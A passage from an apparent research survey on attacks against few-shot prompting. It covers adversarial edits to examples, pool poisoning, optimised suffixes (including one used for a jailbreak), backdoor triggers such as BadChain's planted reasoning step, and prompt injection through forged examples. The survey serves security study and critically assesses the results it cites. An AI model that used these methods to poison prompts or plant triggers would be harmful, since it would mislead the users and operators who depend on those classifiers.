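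Krishna Kumar argues that models of this size cannot learn a reversed rule, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But this rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible. The share of SST-2 answers that followed the reversed labels, 52.6%, is more informative. The model had not adopted the reversed rule, but it had become useless as a classifier, which is enough for an attacker who only wants errors.

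Accidental label errors are a milder problem than deliberate ones, because random errors partly cancel out when a model combines many examples, whereas an attacker can choose false labels that all bias the prediction in the same direction. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, added random errors to the labels in linear regression prompts, using small GPT-2-style transformers trained on that task. Normally distributed errors barely affected performance until their standard deviation reached 0.45, roughly a tenth of the size of a typical label. The model tolerated less noise when the errors rescaled the labels or affected only some of them. Training on noisy labels helped it cope with large errors.

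An attacker who can only change labels is limited mainly by how much of the prompt they control. The largest losses above occurred when every label in the prompt was reversed. Suppose the contractor reverses 10% of the labels in the pool and the program draws eight examples at random. Then 57% of prompts will contain at least one reversed label, but only about one in 2,300 will contain five or more. Choosing examples by similarity to the query can change these odds.

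### Small edits to the wording

A customer who can't relabel a review can still alter its wording. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested what such edits can do. Their method, advICL, changes only the text of the examples and leaves the instruction, the labels and the query as they are. The attacker needs to see the model's scores for the possible answers but doesn't need its weights. The search works as follows:

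1. The program deletes each word of the examples in turn and records the effect on the model's score for the correct answer. It then ranks the words by this effect.
2. Starting with the most influential word, it tries four kinds of edit: inserting a character, deleting one, swapping two, or replacing the whole word.
3. It keeps the edit that lowers the score of the correct answer most, provided that the edited example stays similar enough to the original. An encoder turns both versions into embeddings, and their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts, must be at least 0.8.
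4. If the model still answers correctly, the program moves on to the next word. It stops when the answer changes or when it reaches a set limit.

This is a greedy search, meaning that it takes the best edit available at each step instead of comparing all combinations.

The similarity limit applies to each example separately. A single limit for the whole prompt would let the program garble one example badly, because the others would keep the overall similarity high. Wang and colleagues compared the two limits on SST-2 with eight examples. Human annotators judged 90% of the attacks with separate limits to be coherent, grammatical and fluent, compared with 74% of those with a single limit.

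One successful attack on LLaMA-7B used a short biography of an English footballer as the query. The model originally classified the biography as "athlete" with a probability of 89%. After a few small changes to the examples, such as a misspelling in an entry about a Romanian river, the model classified the biography as "artist" with a probability of 48%.

Wang and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. These are the rates for LLaMA-7B:

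| Dataset | One example | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (topics of encyclopedia entries) | 59.39% | 91.33% | 97.72% |
| TREC (types of question) | 41.95% | 78.43% | 90.75% |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 77.63% | 99.66% | 100.00% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 41.90% | 44.01% | 56.42% |

On DBpedia with eight examples, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 1.8%. It can fall this far below guessing because the program prepares new edits for each query and has access to the correct answer. The model's accuracy before the attack also matters. With eight examples on RTE, which has two possible answers, LLaMA-7B was right only 61.8% of the time before the attack, so many of its correct answers were probably close to the borderline.

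Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning becomes less robust as the number of examples grows. However, the program could edit every example in the prompt, so it had about eight times as much text to edit in an eight-example prompt as in a one-example prompt. They did not test a fixed number of edited examples among a growing number of clean ones, so their finding is compatible with the dilution that Anwar and colleagues observed in small transformers.

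### Edits that work on queries the attacker has not seen

Wang and colleagues' second method, Transferable-advICL, is for attackers who don't know the queries in advance, so it searches for edits that work on many queries. It starts with 15 sample queries that the model classifies correctly and runs advICL on them one at a time, in random order. After each run, it keeps the new edits only if they lower the model's accuracy across all 15. It goes through the set three times.

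The researchers then tested the edited examples on other queries. With eight examples, LLaMA-7B had the following accuracy:

| Dataset | Clean examples | Edits made for one other query | Edits made for 15 other queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 78.55% | 52.66% | 21.74% |
| TREC | 59.40% | 54.31% | 29.65% |
| RTE | 63.89% | 65.31% | 57.72% |
| SST-2 | 93.65% | 71.36% | 55.30% |

On RTE, the attack worked much better when the attacker knew the query. When the program prepared the edits for each query, they succeeded every time, but the transferable version lowered accuracy on unseen queries by only 6 points. On DBpedia, the transferable version kept most of its effect.

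The relation between the number of examples and the damage also became less regular. With more examples, the transferable attack grew stronger on SST-2 and TREC but weaker on RTE. On DBpedia it removed between 72% and 77% of the original accuracy whether the prompt contained one, four or eight examples. This is further evidence against a general rule that longer prompts are more vulnerable.

Transferable-advICL still assumes that the attacker knows exactly which examples the prompt will contain and can query the victim's model while preparing them. These assumptions are more realistic for a fixed list of examples than for a large pool.

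### Poisoning a pool through hidden states

He and colleagues designed ICLPoison for an attacker who knows neither the victim's model nor the queries. Without a query, there is no correct answer whose score the attacker could lower, so the method instead changes the examples to disturb the model's internal representation of the task.

Each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. Earlier research had found that the last token's hidden state carries much of the information about the task that the model has inferred from the examples. He et al. first checked this by adding random noise to these states in Llama2-7B. Accuracy on SST-2 fell, and it fell further when they added noise to every layer than when they added it only to the most informative one.

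To prepare a poisoned example, the attacker places the original before a stand-in query, runs a freely available model and records the last token's hidden state in each layer. The attacker then repeats this with an edited version of the example. The distortion caused by the edit is:

```
distortion = min over layers l of ‖ h_l / ‖h_l‖ − h′_l / ‖h′_l‖ ‖
```

Here h_l is the hidden state in layer l with the original example, h′_l is the hidden state with the edited one, and ‖ ‖ is vector length. Dividing by the length puts all the layers on the same scale. The attacker looks for the edit with the largest distortion, meaning the one whose smallest change across the layers is largest.

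For example, suppose a model has three layers. One edit changes them by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, and another changes them by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. The first edit has a distortion of 0.1 and the second a distortion of 0.3, so the attacker chooses the second. The first causes more change in total but leaves one layer almost unchanged.

He and colleagues tried three kinds of edit, with a limit of five changes per example:

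- **Synonyms:** The program ranks the words by how much deleting each one disturbs the hidden states, then replaces the top five with words of similar meaning.
- **Characters:** It ranks and replaces single characters in the same way.
- **Suffixes:** It adds five tokens to the end of the example, choosing them one at a time. These tokens need not make sense.

The labels stay correct in all three. In the main tests, the researchers poisoned the entire pool and drew five examples at random for each prompt. The table gives the average accuracy across five datasets.

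| Model | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72.3% | 57.9% | 15.5% | 21.9% | 15.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 68.1% | 54.8% | 13.1% | 17.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-J-6B | 64.5% | 55.6% | 12.9% | 16.2% | 11.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.0% | 74.5% | 63.2% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4 | 85.7% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 76.8% | 74.4% |

GPT-4 lost between 9 and 11 points on average, more than twice as much as with random labels. The three open models lost about 50 points, but the results are not directly comparable. The researchers prepared the poisoned examples for each open model on that model itself, whereas for the two GPT models, whose hidden states they could not access, they used examples prepared on Llama2-7B. GPT-4's smaller loss may reflect its greater capability, the mismatch between the models, or both. Examples prepared on Llama2-7B also had less effect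 on other open models than on Llama2-7B itself, although those models still lost more than 30 points on SST-2.

The open models' accuracy is also surprisingly low. On SST-2, Llama2-7B scored 18.5% with poisoned synonyms, although guessing would get about half of the reviews right. Unlike advICL, ICLPoison does not push the model away from the correct answer to a particular query, so there must be another reason for accuracy this far below 50%. Perhaps the model often produced text that was neither "positive" nor "negative", which would count as an error. He and colleagues do not discuss this in their main text. Until someone explains it, the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are a safer guide to the size of the effect.

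Few attackers could alter a whole pool of examples. In a separate test on SST-2 with Llama2-7B, poisoning 10% of the examples reduced accuracy by more than 7 points, and poisoning 20% reduced it by 15. Poisoning the whole pool with synonyms reduced it by 70 points, so the damage was roughly proportional to the share of poisoned examples. When 10% of the pool is poisoned and each prompt uses five random examples, 41% of prompts contain at least one poisoned example. If the whole loss came from these prompts, their accuracy fell by about 17 points on average.

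Changing the layout of the prompt made little difference. Llama2-7B's accuracy with poisoned synonyms stayed between 17.9% and 18.5% in three layouts, although He and colleagues had prepared the examples for only one of them. The attack also worked with three or seven examples per prompt instead of five. An attacker would therefore not need to know the layout or the number of examples.

### Suffixes that force a chosen answer

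ICLPoison causes errors but doesn't control which wrong answer the model gives. In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) attempted a targeted attack that would make the model label every film review "positive" whatever its content. Their method adds a short suffix to each example and leaves the labels and the query unchanged.

The attacker in this study publishes the model and has full access to it, so the search can use gradients. A gradient shows how a small change at one point in the prompt would affect the probability of the target answer. For every suffix position, the program uses gradients to list the most promising tokens. It then tests a random selection of them in the prompt, keeps the best and repeats.

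With eight examples and without the attack, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters correctly classified 81.0% of the negative reviews in SST-2. With the suffixes, it labelled every review "positive". The attack was much weaker with only two examples, lowering accuracy on negative reviews from 86.0% to 73.4%. As in advICL, the attacker could alter every example, so a longer prompt gave the attacker more text to change. The same suffixes also worked when attached to different examples or used with another collection of film reviews.

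Zhou and colleagues used an advICL-style attack as a comparison, which partly repeats the 2023 experiment on a newer model. The attack had a modest effect on Llama 3.1. With eight examples from SST-2, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 83.6% on positive reviews but rose from 81.0% to 85.8% on negative ones, so the average of the two classes fell by less than 5 points. The two studies are not exactly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues were interested in whether the attack produced the answer "positive", while Wang and colleagues counted any error.

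The suffixes could also help with a jailbreak. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 complied with 2.2% of harmful requests when given no examples. Examples of harmful requests being answered did not by themselves increase this rate, but with optimised suffixes it rose to 28.6% for two examples and 62.0% for four. Zhou and colleagues counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so these figures may include some harmless or useless answers.

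Someone who publishes a model could train the unwanted behaviour into it instead of altering the examples. Altering them would be more useful to an attacker who wants to leave a well-known open model unchanged, so that it passes a comparison with the original.

### Renamed variables in code

In programming tasks, an attacker can change an example without changing its meaning. In *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2024) renamed variables in example programs. Renaming local variables does not change how a program runs, so the example's answer remains correct.

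A hypothetical attacker offers developers a tool that selects good examples for their queries. The tool normally works as advertised, but when it detects a chosen keyword in the code, it renames variables in the examples before passing them on. To choose the new names, the tool uses a language model to suggest plausible candidates, ranks the variables by their influence on the output, and tries the candidates one by one until the answer changes.

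In one test, models classified functions from two open-source C projects by whether they contained a security flaw. With five examples, the attack reduced the accuracy of StarChat, a 16-billion-parameter coding model, from 60.31% to 14.55%. The accuracy of CodeLlama, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 64.32% to 25.81%. Before the attack, both were only moderately better than guessing. StarChat was more accurate at recognising whether two pieces of code had the same function, but the attack reduced its accuracy on that task from 83.94% to 19.08%.

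Ge and colleagues report an attack success rate of 40.78% for this last result, although accuracy fell by 64.86 points. They define the rate as the share of cases the model misclassifies after the attack, so it should be at least as large as the fall in accuracy. The accuracy figures are therefore the better measure.

Preparing the examples could take many calls to the model. For StarChat on the flaw-detection task, the program needed an average of 1.3 calls per changed answer with one example and 114 with five. For CodeLlama, it needed 252 with five. Because calls to commercial models cost money, Ge and colleagues used CodeLlama to prepare the examples for the GPT models, with a set of sample queries as in Transferable-advICL.

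The effect of these examples varied by programming language and model. The task was to summarise code, and the researchers scored each summary by its overlap with one written by a person. With three examples, GPT-4-turbo's scores fell by an average of 24.18% for Java but only 4.60% for Python. GPT-3.5's fell by 12.98% for Java and 3.51% for Python. As in ICLPoison, the attack was weaker when the attacker had to prepare it on a model other than the target.

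### Does the attacker need false content?

The edits in advICL, ICLPoison and the code attack leave the labels correct, but a program chooses the edits to mislead the model. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether examples can do harm when they are readable, correctly labelled and not optimised against any model. They call this the gap between an example's correctness and its usefulness.

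For sentiment classification, the researchers reversed the sentiment of the example sentences, often by adding a negation, and updated the labels to match. A sentence like "I can say that this film is wonderful" with the label "positive" became "I can't say that this film is wonderful" with the label "negative". Each prompt had 32 examples and an instruction to do sentiment analysis, and the queries were unaltered reviews.

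Changing all 32 examples lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 96.4% to 56.9% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with neutral factual statements caused only a mild loss, so a shortage of useful examples does not fully explain the drop. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of negated sentences leads the model to treat reversing the sentiment as part of the rule and to apply it to ordinary reviews too.

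The attacker would need to fill most of the prompt with such examples. Llama-2-7B still scored 94.7% when 16 of the 32 examples, chosen at random, had been changed. It scored 88.2% with 24 changed and 72.9% with 28. When the 28 changed examples were the ones closest to the query, accuracy fell to 58.1%. Llama-3.1-8B was instead more sensitive to changes at the start of the prompt.

In a test of logical reasoning, the researchers added irrelevant facts to the examples and rearranged the given statements, without changing the reasoning or the answers. These changes had less effect. When the researchers changed all eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 57.8% to 51.9%.

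An attacker can therefore do harm without any false content, at least to smaller models. A group of customers could add many awkwardly negated reviews to the coffee machine shop's pool. An honest employee would label them all correctly, so checking the labels would not reveal the problem. The theory of context hijacking predicts a similar effect from true but misleading statements. However, the customers would have to supply most of the examples in a prompt, which is difficult under random selection unless they supply most of the pool.

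The changed sentiment examples barely affected the largest models in the two newest families that Qiu and colleagues tested, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5. On the hardest logic problems, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, and from 85.9% to 84.6% for Gemma-4 with 31 billion. Smaller models in both families lost some accuracy on the sentiment task when most of the examples were changed.

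These results are encouraging for newer models, but the researchers fixed the edits in advance. Attacks that search for the most damaging edit have mostly been tested on older models. The newest model tested was Vicuna-7B in Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 in He and colleagues', GPT-4-turbo in Ge and colleagues', and Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, in Zhou and colleagues'. Llama 3.1 largely resisted the advICL-style edits but failed completely against suffixes optimised with its own gradients, so resistance to one kind of edit is weak evidence of resistance to another.

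## Experiments that hide a trigger in the examples

Altered wording or labels lower a model's accuracy on ordinary queries, but a backdoor takes effect only when its trigger appears, so routine accuracy checks may miss it.

### Backdoors in the weights and in the prompt

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, planted backdoors in the models themselves. They took freely available models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters and trained them further on a mixture of normal examples and examples that paired a trigger, a randomly chosen token, with the label the attacker wanted. In their scenario, the attacker offers the finished model to others, so the backdoor has to work with prompts the attacker has never seen.

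In the sentiment task, the trigger produced the attacker's label for 48% of reviews in the smallest model, 99% in the middle one and 100% in the largest, GPT-J. The backdoor in GPT-J succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of 12 unfamiliar prompt layouts. But the extra training damaged other abilities. GPT-J's score for translating German into English fell from 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

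A backdoor in a few-shot prompt causes no such damage and disappears as soon as someone replaces the poisoned examples. Removing one from the weights takes a little further training. In one of the models, 500 steps of training on ordinary web text reduced the backdoor's success rate from 97% to 13%.

The prompt can also weaken a backdoor in the weights. Kandpal and colleagues added the trigger to the examples in the prompt and kept the correct labels, which showed the model that the trigger was unrelated to the label. The attack then succeeded much less often.

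### A trigger with false labels

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes an early test of backdoors in demonstrations. Each prompt contained 16 film reviews from SST-2. The researchers inserted a trigger into some of them and labelled those reviews "positive", whatever their content. They then measured how often the model labelled new reviews "positive" when they contained the trigger.

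| Examples in the prompt | Nonsense word, GPT-3.5 | Nonsense word, GPT-4 | Neutral sentence, GPT-3.5 | Neutral sentence, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random reviews, 8 poisoned | 17% | 11% | 9% | 38% |
| 16 negative reviews, 8 poisoned | 30% | 89% | 22% | 97% |
| 16 random reviews, all poisoned | 55% | 71% | 34% | 73% |

The number of false labels probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows. When the reviews are random, about half of the poisoned ones are positive anyway, so only about four labels are false. When all the reviews are negative, eight labels are false, and only the trigger separates the "positive" examples from the "negative" ones. GPT-4 learned this rule and still classified 95% of ordinary reviews correctly.

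When every example contained the nonsense word and the label "positive", GPT-3.5's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to 76%, while GPT-4's was 94%. The results varied widely between runs. For instance, GPT-4's 73% in the last row has a reported spread of 29 points in either direction.

Subtler triggers, made by rewriting reviews with a particular sentence structure or in the style of the Bible, had less effect. Even with all 16 examples poisoned, they succeeded only 46% and 54% of the time on GPT-4, and 14% and 29% on GPT-3.5. The order of the examples also mattered. The text of *DecodingTrust* describes poisoned examples near the query as more effective, but its results table shows the opposite.

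### A trigger with correct labels

ICLAttack, the clean-label method of Zhao and colleagues, uses either a sentence or a layout change as its trigger. The sentence is a neutral remark about watching a film, which the attacker adds to the end of several negative examples. For the layout change, the attacker slightly alters the wording before the label, both in the poisoned examples and after the query.

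Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on film reviews (SST-2), offensive messages (OLID) and news topics (AG's News), with models of 1.3 to 180 billion parameters. Each prompt had about 10 or 12 examples, four to six of them poisoned. These are some of the results for SST-2:

| Model | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, trigger sentence | Success, trigger sentence | Clean accuracy, changed wording | Success, changed wording |
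|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 88.85% | 88.03% | 98.68% | 87.48% | 94.61% |
| OPT-6.7B | 91.16% | 91.27% | 99.78% | 91.32% | 99.89% |
| OPT-30B | 94.45% | 94.07% | 85.15% | 92.92% | 89.77% |
| OPT-66B | 92.86% | 93.36% | 98.24% | 94.34% | 81.85% |
| Falcon-180B | 92.97% | 94.51% | 86.58% | 95.06% | 80.76% |

The trigger sentence has little effect on its own. With clean examples in the prompt, it made the three smallest OPT models label only 1% to 3% of positive reviews negative. Across the three datasets, Zhao and colleagues report an average success rate of 95.0% for the OPT models. (The individual results for the five sizes up to 30 billion parameters average slightly more, about 96.4%.)

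The OLID results, which include many success rates of 100%, are less convincing. About 72% of the test messages are not offensive, and "not offensive" is the attacker's target. A model that always answered "not offensive" would have an accuracy of 72% and an attack success rate of 100%. OPT-1.3B had an accuracy of 72.14% before the attack, so it may already have been giving that answer for nearly every message.

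The attack's success also depends on where the trigger appears. With OPT-6.7B, it succeeded 99.78% of the time when the trigger sentence came at the end of the examples and the query, 36.19% at the start and 19.80% at random positions. At the end, the sentence is next to the label, which may make the link easier to learn. But in *DecodingTrust*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded most to a trigger at the start of the text, so no position is best for every model.

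The Bayesian account's bound on backdoor success, in its idealised form, predicts that correctly labelled examples have no effect. The SST-2 results contradict this, presumably because the models also learn which words accompany each label.

### Weaker results in later tests

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) repeated ICLAttack on newer models in *ELBA-Bench* and got much weaker results. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate was 43.5% for SST-2 (2 classes), 22.5% for AG's News (4 classes) and 10.6% for DBpedia (14 classes). With test inputs spread evenly over the classes, an accurate classifier would assign about 50%, 25% and 7% of them to the target class even if the trigger had no effect. The attack may therefore have done almost nothing, unless the researchers left out inputs that already belonged to the target class.

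Liu, Liang and colleagues also tried the attack on question answering, where a model is unlikely to give the attacker's answer by chance. The attack succeeded 67% to 72% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but 12% to 15% of the time on GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues had reported a 92.67% success rate on GPT-4 for summarising Chinese texts, but in that test they also used false outputs and a biased instruction.

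Another experiment in *DecodingTrust* fits these weaker results. The GPT models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, after seeing correctly labelled examples in which a grammatical pattern, such as the passive, always came with the same label. Most patterns did not mislead GPT-4, and its accuracy sometimes improved. However, one pattern involving certain verbs reduced its accuracy from 58% to 51%, about the level of guessing. Correct labels can therefore hide a backdoor from a person checking them, but they also make a capable model less likely to follow the trigger.

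### A planted step of reasoning

Tasks that need several steps of reasoning require a different attack. In chain-of-thought prompting, each demonstration shows the steps between the question and the answer, and the model writes similar steps for the query. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked these prompts by adding a false step to some of the demonstrations.

One demonstration asks how many trees workers planted in a grove that had 15 trees before and 21 afterwards. The reasoning gives 21 − 15 = 6. In the poisoned version, the question ends with the trigger, and an extra step multiplies the result by 2.1, so the answer becomes 12.6. The general form is:

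```
clean:     q        x1 … xM          a
poisoned:  q + t    x1 … xM    x*    2.1 × a
```

Here q is the question, x1 to xM are the correct steps and a is the correct answer. The attacker adds the trigger t and the planted step x*. When a new question contains the trigger, the model works out the correct answer and then repeats the planted step. In one illustration, the question asks for a forecast of economic output. The correct answer is 20.8284, but the model gives 2.1 times that, about 43.74.

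Xiang and colleagues compared BadChain with a version of the *DecodingTrust* attack, which adds the trigger and changes the answer but has no planted step, so the model has to infer the rule from pairs such as 6 and 12.6. This attack never succeeded more than 18.3% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4 what the trigger meant, its answers described a special operation if the examples contained the planted step. Without that step, its answers usually gave the trigger no significant role.

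They tested four models on three sets of arithmetic problems and three other tasks. In multiple-choice questions, the planted step moved the answer to the next letter. In yes-or-no questions, it reversed the answer. The trigger was either a short string of symbols or a rare phrase that a language model had suggested.

They report two success rates. The main one is the share of attacked answers that contain the planted step. The stricter one requires the exact answer the attacker wanted, so the model also has to solve the original problem. The table gives averages over all the tasks and both kinds of trigger. The first and last columns are calculated from their individual results.

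| Model | Accuracy without attack | Main success rate | Exact target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 57.9% | 76.6% | 38.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 66.4% | 87.1% | 56.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 85.1% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.0% | 83.1% |

GPT-4 remained accurate on questions without the trigger. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, its accuracy was 91.2% without the attack and 90.9% with it. Some other models lost more accuracy. The attack that used a rare phrase as its trigger reduced Llama 2's accuracy on ordinary GSM8K questions from 49.6% to 30.5%, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

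The 18.3% figure is a slightly unfair measure of the simpler attack, because the main success rate counts responses containing a planted step that this attack's examples never included. Under the stricter measure, the attack produced the reversed answer to as many as 42.4% of yes-or-no questions, but any ordinary mistake on such a question also counts as a reversed answer. With the same poisoned examples and no trigger, PaLM 2 got about 39% of the questions wrong, so the trigger contributed little.

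### How many examples the attacker has to poison

Both attacks require poisoning a large share of the examples in the prompt. ICLAttack's trigger sentence succeeded more than 90% of the time on SST-2 once more than four of the roughly 12 examples contained it. For BadChain on GPT-4, Xiang and colleagues poisoned four of eight examples in GSM8K and five of six in the yes-or-no task. They found that an attacker could choose a suitable share by testing the attack on just 20 questions.

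BadChain's success generally increased with the share of poisoned examples. But when nearly all of them were poisoned, GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary questions fell close to zero. Without clean examples, nothing in the prompt shows that the extra step depends on the trigger, so the model may apply it to every question.

Liu, Liang and colleagues found the same problem when they poisoned all the GSM8K examples. GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 72.52% to 4.58%, and GPT-3.5's from 57.25% to 4.58%. Xiang and colleagues had also poisoned all eight examples for GPT-3.5, but reported an accuracy of 69.0%. Differences between versions of the model might explain the gap, but neither study shows whether they do.

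These shares are hard to reach when the program draws examples at random from a large pool. If an attacker controls 10% of the pool and the program draws 12 examples, only about 2.6% of prompts will contain four or more poisoned ones. The attack is much more practical against a fixed list of examples. It could also work if a retriever picks the poisoned examples for queries that contain the trigger. AgentPoison, an attack on the memory of AI agents, uses this idea.

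### Are stronger reasoners more vulnerable?

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with better reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four models they tested, and the attack had its highest success rate on GPT-4, although they usually poisoned fewer of its examples than GPT-3.5's. They also compared single answers with a majority vote over ten answers, which usually improves reasoning. The attack succeeded at least as often with the vote in 41 of 48 comparisons.

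Four models are too few to establish a trend, and PaLM 2 does not fit it, since it was less accurate than GPT-3.5 but had a slightly higher attack success rate. The stricter measure fits the trend better, but only because a model has to find the correct answer before multiplying it by 2.1.

Liu, Liang and colleagues found that BadChain's planted step appeared more often in GPT-4o's answers than in GPT-3.5's on all five of their reasoning datasets. The difference was tiny on GSM8K (80.15% against 79.39%) but large on another set of arithmetic problems (88.04% against 55.50%). *BackdoorLLM* (2024) repeated the attack on Llama models and found success rates slightly below those in the original study.

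Reasoning models, which train specifically to work through problems at length, provide a more direct test. Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Purity*, tried BadChain on two of them and on an ordinary model, each with 8 billion parameters. They poisoned half of the examples for GSM8K. Before they added any defence, the attack had these success rates:

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (ordinary) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama (reasoning) | Qwen3-8B (reasoning) |
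|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 83.78% | 29.42% | 62.77% |
| CSQA (multiple choice) | 37.18% | 27.68% | 69.21% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 68.47% | 38.52% | 90.22% |
| Letter (joining the last letters of words) | 44.67% | 47.33% | 78.00% |

Xue and colleagues argue that more intelligent reasoning models are easier to manipulate, because Qwen3 solved more problems than the DeepSeek model and was also more vulnerable. But the closest comparison in the study is between the DeepSeek model and the ordinary Llama model, because the DeepSeek model is a Llama model with additional training on reasoning. The DeepSeek model solved slightly more GSM8K problems than the ordinary Llama model but was less vulnerable on three of the four datasets, so reasoning training did not make it easier to attack overall.

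A measure that counts only the attacker's intended answer gives a similar result. By that measure, Qwen3 was more vulnerable than the Llama model on all four datasets, while the DeepSeek model was less vulnerable on three and equal on the fourth. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

Other studies of reasoning models test different attacks. Two of them train a trigger into a model's weights, which makes the model reason at needless length in *BadThink* (2025) and skip its reasoning in *To Think or Not to Think* (2025). In *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), a varied set of attack prompts succeeded 42.51% of the time on reasoning models and 45.53% on comparable ordinary models.

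The ability to follow a pattern is a more plausible explanation than general reasoning strength. BadChain works by having the model copy an explicit step, which a capable model does reliably. ICLAttack relies only on an association between a sentence and a label, and in question answering it worked far better on Llama-2-7B-Chat than on GPT-4. An attack's success on a strong model therefore depends partly on how clearly the examples state the false rule.

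### Who could use these attacks?

An attacker needs control over the examples and, in most versions, a trigger in the query. The attack is most realistic when the attacker also writes the query. Zhao and colleagues describe a spam filter run by a third party, whose users can only submit messages. Someone who tampered with its examples could later send spam containing the trigger. At the coffee machine shop, a hostile contractor could poison a fixed list of examples once and then post reviews as an ordinary customer, without needing any further access to the system.

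BadChain's attack scenario is harder to justify because the victim asks the question and has no reason to include the trigger. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a malicious prompt-writing service or an intruder who intercepts the prompt could add it. The attack may also depend on where the trigger appears. On GSM8K, the attack on GPT-4 succeeded 97.0% of the time when the trigger came at the end of the question, as in the examples, but only 10.0% of the time at the start and 6.0% in the middle.

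A compromised tool that only prepares prompts cannot change the model's reply directly, but it could rewrite the question or add an instruction. In *DecodingTrust*, an instruction that named the trigger and the desired label raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 11% to 100%, without reducing accuracy on ordinary reviews. A direct instruction is therefore easier and more reliable than a hidden pattern for an attacker with access to the whole prompt, although a developer who reads the prompt may find it more suspicious.

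The changed-wording version of ICLAttack has a similar weakness, because it affects every query that uses the altered wording. If the wording is permanent, people will soon notice that the classifier keeps answering "negative". If the attacker can use the altered wording only for selected queries, they already control the program that assembles the prompt and may be able to set the label directly.

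Shared prompt templates are a more plausible route, but someone who poisons a template has no access to the queries, so the trigger would have to occur naturally in some of them. A company might choose the name of a competitor's product so that reviews mentioning it are classified as negative. Neither ICLAttack nor BadChain used this kind of trigger. A product name may be harder to turn into a trigger than a rare phrase, because the model already associates it with other things.

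Another disadvantage of BadChain is that the planted step appears in the answer. Xiang and colleagues reply that users often can't check difficult reasoning, that software may process the answer before anyone reads it, and that nobody reads every answer in a large batch. These are reasonable points, but some of the results, such as 12.6 trees, would look wrong to almost anyone. In one test, when the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain the trigger, it worked out the attacker's answer, 126%, and rejected it as impossible.

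## Experiments that inject false examples through the query

The attacks described so far require access to the stored examples or the assembled prompt. A customer who only submits a review has access to neither, but can write part of the review to look like another example.

### Why a query can contain examples

In the coffee machine prompt, only a line break and the word "Review:" mark where the query begins. The program adds them when it joins the pieces of text, but a customer can type them too. The model has to infer from the layout where each part starts and ends, so it may not treat everything after the last genuine example as a single review.

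Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how easily a user's text could override a prompt's instructions. They took 35 sample prompts published by OpenAI and inserted a command to ignore the instructions and print a chosen phrase. Putting a row of ten separating characters before the command raised the success rate on text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, from 43.6% to 58.6%, probably because the row made the application's own text look finished.

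Willison (2022) coined the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He compared the problem to SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a user's input as part of a command. Sending the command and the data to the database separately prevents this. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but concluded in 2023 that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

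Willison's post also describes an early forged example. Riley Goodside had proposed a safer translation prompt that labelled the English and French lines and put the user's text in quotation marks. Brian Mastenbrook defeated it by entering a finished English and French pair, which made the original job look complete, followed by a new command.

The attacker may not be the person who sends the query. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and warned that injected text can return later if the application stores it. They argue that LLM-integrated applications "blur the line between data and instructions". Few-shot prompts that classify emails or web pages also blur the line between data and examples.

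### An attacker who gets no feedback

*ICL-Evader* (He, Huang and colleagues) presents three attacks on few-shot classifiers. The attacker controls only the query and can't test it on the model beforehand. But the attacker knows what few-shot prompts commonly look like, because researchers and developers publish them, and has some harmless texts of the kind the classifier accepts.

They tested three tasks in which someone has a reason to avoid detection:

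- **Sentiment:** 4,360 film-review texts from SST-2. The attacker wants negative reviews to pass as positive.
- **Toxic comments:** 2,500 toxic and 2,500 harmless comments. The attacker wants toxic ones to pass as harmless.
- **Illicit promotions:** 2,800 advertisements for illicit goods or services and 2,800 other texts. The attacker wants the advertisements to pass as harmless.

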